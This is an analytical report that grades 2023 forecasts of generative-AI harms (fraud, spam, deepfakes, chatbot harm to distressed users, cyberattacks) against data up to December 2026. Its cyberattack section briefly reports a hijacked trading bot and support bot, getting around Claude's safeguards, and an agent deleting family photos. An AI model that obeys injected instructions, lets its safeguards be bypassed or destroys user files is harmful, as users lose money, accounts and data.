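In 2024, Deloitte predicted that generative AI could enable American fraud losses to reach $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. It scored each of the 26 types of fraud that the FBI tracks on how much generative AI might increase the risk. Based on past trends and the views of its own fraud specialists, it then assumed a growth rate for each type under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios of AI use. The conservative scenario came to about $22 billion, according to Biometric Update, so $40 billion is near the top of a wide range.

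The starting figure of $12.3 billion is close to the FBI's total for all internet crime in 2023. The forecast therefore covers all reported fraud, with AI as a reason for its growth. Biometric Update described the whole $40 billion as losses from AI-powered fraud, much as headlines in 2023 had presented Goldman's estimate of work exposed to AI as an estimate of lost jobs.

Deloitte's forecast has so far been accurate about total losses. Its annual growth rate of 32% implies $21.4 billion in 2025, and the actual figure was $20.9 billion. Its forecast of $40 billion in 2027 is slightly inconsistent with that rate, which would produce only about $37 billion. Reaching $40 billion would now take growth of 38% a year. If losses keep growing at the 2025 rate of 26%, they will reach about $33 billion in 2027, well short of the $40 billion forecast but about 50% above the conservative scenario.

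The forecast has done much worse on how AI would raise losses. Deloitte singled out business email as especially vulnerable to AI fraud and estimated that losses to AI-generated email fraud could reach $11.5 billion by 2027 in the aggressive scenario. Losses to all business email compromise, with or without AI, were barely a quarter of that in 2025 and had hardly grown in two years. If total fraud losses do approach $40 billion, fake investments will probably be the reason, and the forecast will have been right partly by luck. If the $40 billion is read as a forecast of AI fraud alone, AI-related losses would have to grow 45-fold between 2025 and 2027 to reach it.

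### Verdicts on fraud

| Claim | Measure and threshold | Verdict, end of 2025 | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction: criminals use generative AI to defraud many people by the end of 2025 | 1,000 complaints a year in the US | Cannot be scored | Borne out |
| Size: AI is involved in a large part of American fraud by the end of 2025 | A tenth of reported losses | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |
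| Growth: AI causes most of the rise in American fraud between 2022 and 2025 | Half of the increase in reported losses | Cannot be scored | Overstated |
| Voice cloning: fake calls from relatives become a major type of fraud by the end of 2025 | 1% of reported losses | Cannot be scored | Overstated |
| Phishing: AI writes phishing as effective as an expert's by the end of 2025 | Equal click rates in an experiment | Borne out | Borne out |
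| Alexander: deceptive AI mostly serves cryptocurrency scams by the end of 2025 | Half of AI-related losses | Cannot be scored | Borne out |
| Deloitte: American fraud losses reach $40 billion by 2027 | Losses reported to the FBI | Not yet due | Not yet due |

Most of the changes between the two dates came from the FBI's first count of AI complaints, published in April 2026. The verdict on direction would hold even if nine in ten of those complaints mentioned AI by mistake. The claim about size can't be settled, because nobody knows how often victims fail to notice AI. The labeled share of losses is 4.3%, but the true share would exceed a tenth if victims had missed AI in somewhat more than half of the losses where criminals used it.

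The verdict on growth is a judgment, because AI could have caused six times the losses labeled as AI-related without anyone proving it. The judgment is based on the pace of fraud before ChatGPT, when losses were already rising at nearly the same pace in dollars, and on the weak growth in email and British impersonation scams, where AI should have helped criminals most. If the threshold were a tenth of the growth, the claim would be impossible to score. The verdict on voice cloning is firmer, because losses would have to be about 40 times the reported figure to reach 1%. The verdict on Alexander's claim depends on the measure. The claim would count as overstated if the threshold were half of AI-related complaints instead of half of the money.

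## Did machine-written spam fill inboxes, websites and submission queues?

Spam can do harm even when it fools nobody, because someone still has to filter it, scroll past it or read it. In 2023 people worried about AI spam in email, where filters already caught most junk; on the web, where cheap pages can earn advertising money if search engines send them visitors; and in the queues of stories, books and papers waiting for an editor or reviewer. AI reduced the effort of writing in all three, but the effects depended on how much effort writing had taken before and on who had to read the result.

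### Was writing ever the spammer's main cost?

In their AI as Normal Technology post on the LLaMA leak, Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that writing was the spammer's main cost. They drew on the economics in Herley's *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*. Scammers spend time on each reply, and replies from people who will never pay waste that time. A far-fetched story about West African riches puts off all but the most gullible, who are the ones worth answering.

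Suppose a scammer emails a million people. A plausible letter gets 10,000 replies, 80 of them from people who will pay $1,000. An absurd letter gets 200 replies, 50 of them from people who will pay the same amount. If each reply takes $20 worth of the scammer's time, the plausible letter loses $120,000 and the absurd one makes $46,000.

Jenna Burrell drew on her fieldwork to dispute Herley's paper. Herley assumed that scammers could collect money in any country, so they had no practical need to mention Nigeria. Burrell replied that they found it difficult to move money from abroad. She also noted that their stories had become more plausible over time, while Herley's theory implied the opposite. *Problematic Empowerment* (Burrell, 2008) describes scammers' tales of political turmoil, corruption and tragedy as dramatic but stereotyped pictures of Africa. This suggests a simpler explanation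 for the absurd letters, that the scammers were trying to write what foreigners would believe.

Even if Herley was right, his argument gives little reason to expect LLMs to have only a small effect. If a chatbot can handle each reply for 10 cents, the plausible letter in the example makes $79,000 and the absurd one just under $50,000, so the scammer no longer needs to discourage anyone from replying. On this view, LLMs would have their main effect by answering replies, which a count of AI-written first emails does not measure.

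### AI-written email

Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago produced the best count of those first emails, working with Barracuda, a company that sells email security. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes how they ran AI detectors on unsolicited and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. Like Visokay and colleagues, they used text written before ChatGPT's release to estimate the rate of false alarms.

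By April 2025, AI was writing an estimated 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise attacks. The second figure is probably lower because a short request for money to one carefully chosen employee takes little writing.

The AI-written emails were more formal than those written by people and had fewer grammatical mistakes, but they were no more urgent. Some were reworded versions of the same message, apparently to test which wording got past filters and attracted more clicks. The researchers concluded that attackers were polishing their messages rather than changing their tactics. They studied the emails' language and did not measure whether more recipients fell for them. Asaf Cidon, one of the Columbia professors, said it was not "something to panic over—yet" (Wang 2025, *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*).

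Barracuda's title also goes further than the data. The company sampled emails that its systems had already detected, and spam that reaches an inbox may be different. A 51% share doesn't mean that people received more spam. The security company Kaspersky estimated that spam made up about 49% of all email in 2022, 46% in 2023 and 47% in 2024. AI seems mostly to have replaced text that spammers would have written or copied anyway.

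Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a field experiment to test whether phishing emails personalized with large language models work better. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, they sent simulated phishing emails to about 7,700 people at a university as part of its security training.

| Type of phishing email | Share of people who clicked |
|---|---|
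| Generic, written by AI | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by people | 4.1% |
| Personalized by AI | 10.0% |
| Personalized by people | 24.2% |

AI made no noticeable difference for generic emails, as the sceptics would have expected. It did for personalized emails, where writing took most of the effort. The researchers needed nearly 12 hours to write 100 of them by hand, or about half an hour of work for each click. Their software searched the web for each address, summarized what it found and wrote the email for about 3 cents, or 30 cents a click.

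People still wrote much more effective phishing emails than the models did, although only 99 recipients got the emails that people had personalized. In Heiding's 2024 experiment, by contrast, fully automated emails did as well as those by human experts. The results may differ because Czybik and colleagues used small models that an attacker could run privately. They had also warned participants about phishing a week earlier. The people with the most information online were the least likely to click on the AI's emails. With more material to work from, the models paraphrased more and kept fewer of the details that made an email feel personal.

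The experiment measured clicks, not losses, and the researchers had arranged for the emails to bypass the university's spam filter. When they ran 3,949 of their emails through the filter, it flagged one. Campaigns were easier to detect once they left a pattern, such as repeated sender names. This helps against bulk spam, which has to reuse servers and addresses, but less against a criminal who sends a few hundred tailored messages.

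### Where did the 90% claim come from?

The most quoted number about AI on the web is the estimate that 90% of online content would be synthetic by 2026. Kahlert (2023), in *Less is more, but it's already all 'too much'*, took it to cover everything on the internet and attributed it to "a new Europol report", which was by then more than a year old. Europol's *Facing reality?* (2022), which is about deepfakes and the police, has one sentence on the subject, citing experts' estimates that "as much as 90% of online content may be synthetically generated" by 2026. Its footnote cites only *Deepfakes*, a 2020 book by the political consultant Nina Schick.

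Schick gave a different version in an April podcast interview, Wiblin and Harris's *#96* (2021), saying that some experts she had spoken to thought up to 90% of online audiovisual content would be synthetic by the end of the decade. She did not name them, and twice called the number a "punchy stat", though she thought the direction was clear. A speaker profile of Schick, Riva Media's *Nina Schick author, advisor and speaker, specialising in Generative AI*, also gives 2030 as the book's date for the prediction.

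So the deadline seems to have moved forward by about four years, and a guess about video, images and sound became a claim about all content. People repeating Europol's figure then dropped "as much as" and "may". None of these sources explains how the number was calculated. Europol expected most synthetic media to be used for gaming and other harmless purposes, so it did not present the number as a forecast of spam or deception.

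The claim was far too high for text. At the pace Visokay and colleagues measured, the share of web pages with AI text, about 24% in August 2026, would not reach 90% until 2034.

Images and video are harder to judge because nobody has a comparable count, and the answer depends on what counts as synthetic. Europol's definition included media "generated or manipulated" with AI, and many phones now use AI to process ordinary photographs. If those photographs count, the claim could already be true of photographs, but it would mean very little.

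### AI text on new pages

The share of AI text is higher among new articles than across the whole web, which still includes many pages from before 2022. Graphite, a search marketing firm, ran a sample of English-language articles from Common Crawl through an AI detector. The detector classed 52% of the newest articles as mainly AI-written in Graphite's 2025 study and 50% in a repeat count in early 2026, according to UTS (2026). The share had risen steeply in 2023 but then stopped growing.

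In Graphite's tests, the detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed 0.6% of articles that Graphite had generated with GPT-4o. Correcting for both errors lowers the 52% figure to about 50%. The detector probably misses more in practice, since publishers may use a different model or edit the text. Many news sites also block Common Crawl, so the sample underrepresents articles from organizations that pay reporters.

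The definition of an AI page affects the results even more than the detector's errors do. Ahrefs, which sells search marketing tools, examined 900,000 new pages in April 2025 and found some AI text on 74% of them, but only 2.5% were entirely AI-written. Most mixed human and AI text, such as a human draft tidied up by a chatbot.

These figures don't measure what people read. Graphite also found that people had written 86% of the articles in Google's search results. In March 2024, Google had banned "scaled content abuse", the mass production of pages by AI or people to manipulate search rankings. The ban may have helped keep AI articles out of the results, though publishers with established audiences would probably have ranked higher anyway. If half of new articles are AI-written but only 14% of those in search results are, many of the AI articles have hardly any readers.

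### NewsGuard's count of AI news sites

Since the spring of 2023, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, has counted sites that publish AI text as news. In its first count, that May, it found 49 in seven languages, according to iTnews' *AI powering clickbait news sites*. By 8 June it had listed 150 (NewsGuard, 2023). By March 2026, the total had reached 3,006 in 16 languages.

That is a 61-fold increase in under three years, but the counting method changed during that time. *The rise of AI-generated news websites*, from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, reports that analysts made the first count by searching for phrases that chatbots tend to produce, then using software to check the sites they found. This caught only publishers careless enough to leave such phrases in. NewsGuard (2026) describes a newer system in which a detector from the company Pangram Labs flags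 likely sites and analysts review them.

Better detection probably explains part of the recent growth. In March 2026, NewsGuard reported that it was finding 300 to 500 new sites a month and that its total had more than doubled in a year. Doubling from about 1,500 takes only 125 new sites a month, so the pace of discovery must have jumped late in that year. The new detection system may have been finding sites that already existed.

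The list is still far from complete. Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reports that one project has identified more than 15,000 AI-generated news sites in French alone. NewsGuard's stricter criteria may account for some of the difference. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* (Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues) counts a site only if it has a substantial amount of AI content, conceals this from readers, looks like the work of human journalists and operates without significant human oversight. NewsGuard's press release on the new system leaves out the oversight condition.

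Most of these sites seem to exist to earn advertising money. Automated systems place ads without regard to a page's content, so a site can earn money from well-known brands without dealing with them. In October 2025, a site called News 24 published a false story that Coca-Cola had threatened to drop its Super Bowl sponsorship over the halftime performer. Coca-Cola was not a sponsor. Ads for Expedia, AT&T and other large companies ran beside the story.

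NewsGuard linked 358 of the 3,006 sites, or 12%, to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation. The two kinds of site can also help each other. For example, Russian state media picked up a content farm's false claim that two American senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine. The claim then spread to large social media accounts in the United States.

Some publishers gain readers by buying existing news sites. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites...* (Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes Brown Brothers Media, which filled the sites it bought with AI articles. The company stopped publishing, at least temporarily, in September 2026. A failing news site still has a familiar name and links from other sites, which a new content farm lacks. The company's strategy fits the sceptics' view that attracting readers is harder than producing text.

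### Magazines, bookshops and journals

Spammers who submit work to an editor don't have trouble getting it read, because the editor has promised to read it. Clarkesworld, a science fiction magazine that pays 12 cents a word, was the first well-known victim. Its editor, Neil Clarke, usually banned a few people a month for plagiarism. He banned about 100 in January 2023, and more than 500 by 20 February, mostly for machine-written stories. He then closed submissions for about three weeks.

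Clarke blamed people who promoted ChatGPT as an easy way to make money. A 4,000-word story would earn $480, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance of acceptance was worth 48 cents, more than the story cost to generate. The stories were bad, but the magazine's staff still had to deal with every one.

Amazon took a milder step in September 2023, when it limited authors to three new self-published books a day. It also began asking them to disclose AI-generated content to the company, but it did not share this information with customers. The limit still allows more than 1,000 books a year, far more than a novelist needs. Amazon said it was acting to prevent abuse and had not seen a spike in new titles, so the limit alone does not show that machine-written books were flooding the store.

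Scientific publishing has been slower to react. In October 2025, the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had reviewed and accepted them. Its moderators said that LLMs had made such papers easy to produce, and that many were little more than annotated lists of references.

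AI has also increased output by genuine researchers. In *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), Kusumegi and colleagues estimated that scientists posted about a third more papers on arXiv after they apparently began writing with LLMs. Ambitious researchers may have adopted the tools sooner, so AI may not have caused the whole increase. The study also found that polished writing had become a poor sign of quality, which makes a reviewer's job harder.

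Reviewers have turned to AI too. Pangram Labs analyzed about 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference, and classed 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated, compared with only 1% of the papers. Submissions had risen from about 11,600 to about 19,500 in a year, and the roughly 200 papers classed as fully AI-generated accounted for less than 3% of the increase. Some of the others were written with AI's help, and the conference had too few people willing to read so many papers carefully.

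Software projects that pay for reports of security flaws have much the same problem as Clarkesworld. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports in January 2026 after a stream of worthless AI-written ones. A few months earlier, he had praised a researcher who used AI tools to find dozens of real bugs in curl. The low-quality reports came from people who could submit them without penalty and might be paid if one happened to be right.

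### Uploaded but seldom played

Music has the clearest data on the gap between what people upload and what others consume. Deezer, a French streaming service, uses its own detector to label AI-generated tracks. In January 2025 it was receiving about 10,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 10% of all new music. By November the number had reached 50,000 a day, or 34%.

Those tracks accounted for only about 0.5% of listening, and Deezer judged that up to 70% of their plays were fraudulent. If 70% were fake, genuine plays of the tracks made up about 0.15% of all listening. Fraudsters use bots to play the tracks they upload, which lets them collect royalties without attracting real listeners. Those royalties come out of a pool that the service shares among all artists.

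Deezer measures only its own service, and its detector works best on music from the generators it was built to detect. Even if the detector missed half of the AI tracks, AI music's share of listening would probably still be small.

### Why did propaganda get more attention?

Among the 2023 forecasts about the amount of AI material, those about spam were the most accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor had already listed search engine spam, the magazine flooded with submissions, and student cheating as the misuse they could find. Bender and Hanna's description of synthetic text as a pollutant also fits the supply of web pages fairly well, but it fits search results less well. AI propaganda, by contrast, remained a small part of election falsehoods in 2024.

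Spam was a minor topic in 2023, probably in part because its harms were undramatic. Clarkesworld's editors lost some weeks, and a musician might lose a fraction of a cent per play. By contrast, people warned that propaganda threatened democracy, and they could name the 2024 American election as a time when the harm might occur. Spam was also familiar, and people who remembered the inboxes of the early 2000s knew that filters had mostly dealt with it.

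Spam was also easy to confuse with deliberate disinformation. Marcus's first example of a wave of misinformation was Stack Overflow, where people carelessly posted wrong answers. NewsGuard tracks content farms under the heading of misinformation, even though most of them seem to be after advertising money. Evidence of spam often looked like evidence for the more frightening forecast. The confusion mattered because the remedies differ. A publisher can discourage spam by limiting submissions or withholding payment, but these measures do little to stop a government that is willing to lose money on disinformation.

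### Verdicts on spam

| Claim | Measure and threshold | Verdict, end of 2025 | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email: AI writes much of the world's spam by the end of 2025 | Half of detected spam | Borne out | Borne out |
| Inboxes: AI makes spam a larger part of email by the end of 2024 | A rise of 5 percentage points since 2022 | Overstated | Overstated |
| Web: AI writes a large share of new articles by the end of 2025 | A third of new articles in English | Borne out | Borne out |
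| Europol: 90% of online content is synthetic by 2026 | 90% of web pages with AI text | Not yet due | Overstated |
| Schick: 90% of audiovisual content online is synthetic by 2030 | No agreed measure | Not yet due | Not yet due |
| Submissions: machine-written work disrupts publishing by the end of 2025 | Three organizations that close, limit or restrict submissions | Borne out | Borne out |
| Music: AI tracks take a large share of listening by the end of 2025 | A tenth of plays on Deezer | Overstated | Overstated |

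The verdict on email is based on one company's data, and 51% is only just above the threshold. But the researchers meant their estimate to be conservative, so the verdict is safer than it looks. If the threshold for new articles were half, the result would be too close to call, because it would depend on the detector's errors.

The verdict on Europol's claim would be much harder to change. Even Ahrefs's count, which included pages with only a little AI text, was well below 90%, and it covered only new pages. The submissions verdict means that several organizations changed their rules, not that most were overwhelmed. Amazon acted as a precaution, so the claim passes because of Clarkesworld, arXiv and Stack Overflow's ban on ChatGPT answers. It would be impossible to score if it required that a tenth of all magazines or journals had to close to submissions, because nobody collects those figures.

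## Which harms did the 2023 debate miss or rank too low?

To find harms that hardly anyone predicted, it helps to start with records of what went wrong and then check whether anyone warned of it in 2023. Scoring the best-known predictions shows who predicted too much, but it misses these harms.

### What the incident records contain

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, analyzed 499 publicly reported incidents in which generative AI was at fault. They drew the incidents from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, where people review each entry. They left out the OECD's larger database because software compiles it.

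Two of the researchers coded each case for what failed, who suffered and up to two harms. In *Existing Risks of Generative AI*, a slide presentation of the study, Li and Bickersteth give the example of a Colorado lawyer who filed a motion citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. They recorded two failures, the model's invention and the lawyer's improper use of it. The harms were to reputation and civil rights, and the victims were the lawyer and the client. When a report didn't show whether harm had occurred, the researchers assumed the worst plausible outcome, so their counts include some harms that may never have happened.

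The table compares their counts with the list of disaster scenarios that Axios published in May 2023. The last column adds up the counts from two quarterly editions of Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), which cover 257 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between February and July 2026. These incidents involve AI of every kind, including robotaxis, and the categories only roughly match.

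| Harm | Place on Axios's list | Li and colleagues' 499 incidents | 257 incidents added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation and scams | Second | 108 | 49 |
| Political manipulation | Third | 95 | 41 |
| Sexual images and sexualized abuse | Absent | 46 | 23 |
| Chatbots that endanger users or others | Absent | 5 deaths, 1 case of self-harm | 20 |
| Cyberattacks | First | 11 | At most 16 |
| Job losses | A note under another entry | 1 | At most 5 |

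These numbers are a poor guide to how large each harm is. Job losses appear only once in the older set because the databases record single events, not slow declines in hiring. Political manipulation ranks second, although AI generated only a small share of the election falsehoods in 2024. Li and colleagues warn that deepfake impersonations may be overreported because they are sensational. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that such databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. The 2026 additions are even less like a random sample. Many come from Kosovo, for example, because Atherton searched the local press there for cases that foreign media had missed.

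The totals are also a poor measure of growth. Reports of AI incidents rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, according to Booth (2026) in TIME. But the OECD notes that incidents have become a smaller share of all news about AI, so growing press interest may explain part of the rise. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that the totals could also understate growth, because journalists may stop covering individual failures as AI becomes routine.

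The records can show that a harm exists and keeps recurring. They show this for sexual images and for chatbots that endanger their users, neither of which was on Axios's list. The list also omitted careless errors in formal documents, such as invented citations in court filings, which account for 29 of the 2026 additions. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that kind of harm.

### Sexual images made without consent

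Critics of the extinction debate named this harm in 2023. Bender and Hanna listed it in Scientific American among the "existing dangers" of AI, and Simon, Altay and Mercier mentioned it too. The pause letter's four questions did not cover it.

In a widely reported case the same year, students at a secondary school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nudes, which then spread through messaging groups (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, 2026). The girls had never used the app, so safeguards designed to protect its users' wellbeing could not have protected them.

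Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 reported incidents in which AI harmed or endangered children. The main harm to the child was sexualization in 316 of them and sexual exploitation in another 131, together about a third of the total. The researchers caution that the ranking of harms reflects what reaches the press, and a child's growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces an event that anyone would report.

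Sexual harms made up about 9% of both Li and colleagues' incidents and the 2026 additions, so there is no sign in these records that they grew faster than other reported harms. But one incident can include a great deal of abuse. The database has a single entry for the case of a New Jersey man whom prosecutors accused of publishing hundreds of albums of AI-generated pornography, under the Take It Down Act, an American law against publishing intimate images without consent. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites sexual deepfakes as a harm common enough that population surveys would measure it better than incident reports.

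The sceptics' argument that it is hard to find an audience does not apply here, because a fake of a classmate can do serious harm in one group chat, whereas a fake of a politician needs a large audience to affect an election. A fake of a classmate can also do harm when everyone knows it is fake since, as Atherton observes, authenticity can matter less than the damage. Photoshop made such images possible decades ago, but few teenagers had the skill or patience to make them. The fact that fakes became easier to make therefore probably mattered much more for this harm than for election disinformation.

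The 2023 debate also focused on models that produce text, such as ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the leaked LLaMA. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of reported incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*. When Li and colleagues could identify the tool behind fake nudes, it was built on an open model such as the image generator Stable Diffusion. People who feared that criminals would misuse downloadable models were partly right, but they worried mostly about propaganda and scams.

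The debate covered this kind of harm, but many prominent warnings gave it too little weight. Bender and Hanna gave it the right priority, but they were describing harm that was already happening and did not forecast how common it would become.

### Chatbots and distressed users

In December 2022, Marcus predicted in WIRED that the first death linked to a chatbot would come the next year. The following spring, news outlets reported that a Belgian man had died by suicide after six weeks of intense conversations with a chatbot built on GPT-J, an open model. Marcus wrote that nobody could fully establish the cause and that the man was clearly already vulnerable. He expected more such incidents, "perhaps many more, hundreds or thousands", because companies were releasing chatbots so quickly and with so little regulation.

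He still ranked this danger below misinformation, cybercrime and job disruption, which he thought would probably affect society more. There were a few other early warnings, such as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Will AI make us crazy?* (2023). OpenAI had not anticipated that ChatGPT would become so popular as a psychotherapist, according to Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025).

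Altman and Alexander had also considered how chatbots might influence people in private conversations, but they were thinking about deception. In practice, people sought out chatbots knowing what they were. Mengesha and colleagues cite a spring 2025 survey in which 52% of American teenagers regularly used AI companions and 12% used them for emotional support. The bots could do harm without anyone intending it. Jiao and colleagues point out that a long relationship with a chatbot can end badly even if no single reply breaks a safety rule, so tests that check one reply at a time will miss the problem.

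By early 2026, OpenAI faced at least eight wrongful-death lawsuits, according to Marcus's *A few dark words about chatbots and death*. Google and Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and mental health. The lawsuits are evidence that families blame chatbots, but neither a complaint nor a settlement proves what caused a death.

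Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how often chatbots in the United States encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when users sought support. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this rate to the American users of all the main chatbots. They then used OpenAI's tests to estimate that about 60% of the replies were unsafe until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

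| Estimate for the United States | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which users sought support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with an unsafe response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share that were unsafe | 60% | About 33% |

A typical conversation became safer, but the number of unsafe ones grew because many more people were using chatbots. The yearly totals don't show an improvement late in 2025. Between January 2024 and December 2025, the number of American users grew about sevenfold, while the share of conversations that were unsafe fell by a slightly larger factor. On these assumptions, the last month had about as many unsafe conversations as the first.

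The true numbers could be quite different. OpenAI ran its tests on deliberately challenging conversations, so unsafe replies were probably less common in ordinary ones. Other companies' chatbots may have been worse than ChatGPT, and an unsafe reply doesn't necessarily lead to an injury or death. Even so, incident databases clearly capture very little of this harm. After removing duplicates and general articles from the OECD's American entries, the researchers found one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025.

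Marcus correctly predicted the kind of harm and when the first case would occur. Most others left this harm out, and by the time it became a major public issue, millions of people were already confiding in chatbots. It is less certain whether Marcus ranked it too low. This harm has identifiable victims, while nobody has shown that AI-made misinformation changed a national election. However, job disruption could still affect far more people.

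### Cyberattacks

For two years after Axios reported Amodei's worry about a massive expansion of cyberattacks, there was little public evidence of one. Only 11 of the 499 incidents Li and colleagues examined involved cyberattacks.

Incident records are especially weak on this subject. Mengesha and colleagues concluded that the data could not show whether AI-related cyberattacks were becoming more common or more harmful. Attackers do not disclose which tools they use, and failed attacks usually go unreported. The low count was therefore weaker evidence against Amodei's warning than a similar count of public deepfakes would have been against a prediction that there would be a great many of them.

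Clearer cases began to appear in November 2025, when Anthropic published a report on what it called the first reported espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. The database's 2026 additions include the theft of Mexican government data by someone who had reportedly gotten around Claude's safeguards, a ransomware operation reportedly driven by an LLM, and an extortion attempt in which AI helped the attacker break into a company's cloud account. These records show AI taking a larger part in attacks, but not how many attacks would have happened without it.

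The models' limited abilities probably explain much of the delay. Writing malicious code is only one step in an attack, and skilled criminals could already do it. AI became more useful to them once it could work through a series of steps with little help.

Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about hijacked assistants also came true. In May 2026, someone reportedly used a disguised message to make a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok transfer $200,000 in cryptocurrency tokens. Attackers also reportedly used Meta's AI support bot to take over well-known Instagram accounts. These attacks depended on what companies had allowed the systems to do as well as on how capable the models were.

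AI agents can also cause damage without an attacker. Seven of the incidents added to the database between February and April 2026 were agent failures, and in several of them users lost files or databases. One agent reportedly deleted a folder containing 15 years of family photographs while tidying a desktop. Axios's list did not include accidents of this kind.

### Verdicts on neglected and late harms

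| Claim | Measure and threshold | Verdict, end of 2025 | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Hanna: sexual deepfakes are a serious harm | Two dozen documented incidents | Borne out | Borne out |
| Axios's list: sexual deepfakes are not a leading near-term danger | The same | Understated | Understated |
| Marcus: a death is linked to a chatbot in 2023 | One reported case | Borne out | Borne out |
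| Marcus: hundreds of similar incidents follow by the end of 2025 | 100 deaths in which a chatbot played a part | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |
| Axios's list: harm to distressed users is not a leading near-term danger | Three wrongful-death lawsuits | Understated | Understated |
| Amodei: AI massively expands cyberattacks by the end of 2025 | Twice as many as without AI | Cannot be scored | Cannot be scored |
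| AI plays a large part in real cyberattacks by the end of 2025 | Three well-documented cases | Overstated | Borne out late |

The two verdicts of "understated" are judgments about priorities, because leaving a harm off a list of five doesn't mean predicting that it won't happen. The verdicts would be unfair to Axios's experts if the question had been which dangers could do the most damage to a whole society, since the list was about disasters. But readers and politicians also used such warnings to decide what to worry about first.

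Marcus's forecast of hundreds of incidents can't be scored. Far fewer deaths appear in news reports and lawsuits, but most harmful conversations stay private. Whether the last claim came true on time depends on how many cases it requires. If one were enough, Anthropic's November 2025 report would confirm it.

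## How much weight should current warnings get in light of this record?

### Forecasters who marked their own work

A few people later graded their own 2023 predictions. Marcus did so around New Year 2025. He wrote that AI-generated misinformation had become more widespread, as he had warned, but that its effects were "less than I feared", though he was still concerned. He counted his predictions of the first chatbot-linked death and the corruption of the internet as correct. He called his forecast of disillusionment with AI in 2024 overstated, and admitted he had been "flat out wrong" about investors, who kept funding OpenAI. The review does not mention his prediction that the 2024 election would be a "train wreck".

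Marcus also made 25 predictions for 2025 and sorted them by confidence, which few people had done in 2023. Many of the high-confidence ones were very safe. He expected copyright lawsuits to continue, models to keep making things up, and AI to replace less than 10% of the workforce within the year. One reader replied that even 5% would be massive. Anyone can get a high hit rate with predictions like these, so a hit rate means little unless you know how hard the predictions were. A more informative prediction, made with low confidence, was that 2025 might bring a large cyberattack in which generative AI played an important part. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign run largely by AI.

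Michael Osborne of Oxford University changed his mind sooner. In late 2023 he criticized "AI minimizers" who denied the risk of deepfakes, according to The Daily Beast's *Deepfakes Haven't Destroyed Democracy—Yet*, an opinion article from mid-2024. By then he was comparing what AI adds to misinformation with what a snowball adds to the ocean. Many others had made the same mistake. Simon and Altay quote the organizer of an expert working group whose participants all admitted they had expected generative AI to play a bigger role in the 2024 elections.

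In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay on 78 election deepfakes, Kapoor and Narayanan recalled predicting that there would be no "misinformation apocalypse" and argued that the evidence now supported them. The evidence did support them on elections. But they set aside the four financial scams in the collection as a different problem, even though their own 2023 warning about personalized conversation had covered fraud as well as disinformation. They also had to correct the essay's introduction, which originally said that most of the AI use was not deceptive, when the figure was exactly half.

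Simon could cite an even plainer forecast. In October 2023, *Fears about the impact of Generative AI on misinformation are overblown* predicted "at best, modest effects" on misinformation. But self-reviews are a weak basis for comparing forecasters, because people choose which of their predictions to revisit.

### Three lessons and their exceptions

Predictions about how much AI material there would be generally held up better than predictions about its effects. By 2025 AI was writing about half of detected spam and a large share of new web articles, while nobody has shown that AI-made falsehoods swung a national election. One reason is that an effect depends on more steps. Someone has to make the fake, and voters have to see it, believe it, and vote differently as a result. If each step has a 70% chance of happening, the chance of all four is only 24%.

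There are exceptions in both directions. The claim that 90% of online content would be synthetic by 2026 was about volume, and it was far too high. Marcus's prediction of a death linked to a chatbot was about an effect, and it came true on time. Freelance writers also lost work within months. Few steps separated the technology from the harm in these last two cases. Clients, for example, only had to decide that ChatGPT's copy was good enough.

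Harms also tended to come later than the warnings implied. AI-made political ads, a shrinking call center industry and AI-run cyberattacks had all arrived by December 2026, but after their deadlines of the end of 2025 or earlier. Some of this lateness comes from the scoring, because most people gave no date for their warnings and somebody had to choose one for them. Other harms came quickly, such as the machine-written stories that forced Clarkesworld to close submissions less than three months after ChatGPT came out. Harms seem to have taken longer when a company, a campaign or a criminal group first had to change how it worked than when one person with a chatbot could cause them.

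It would be a mistake to assume that every predicted harm that hasn't happened is merely late, because a forecast can never be proven wrong if its deadline can always be extended.

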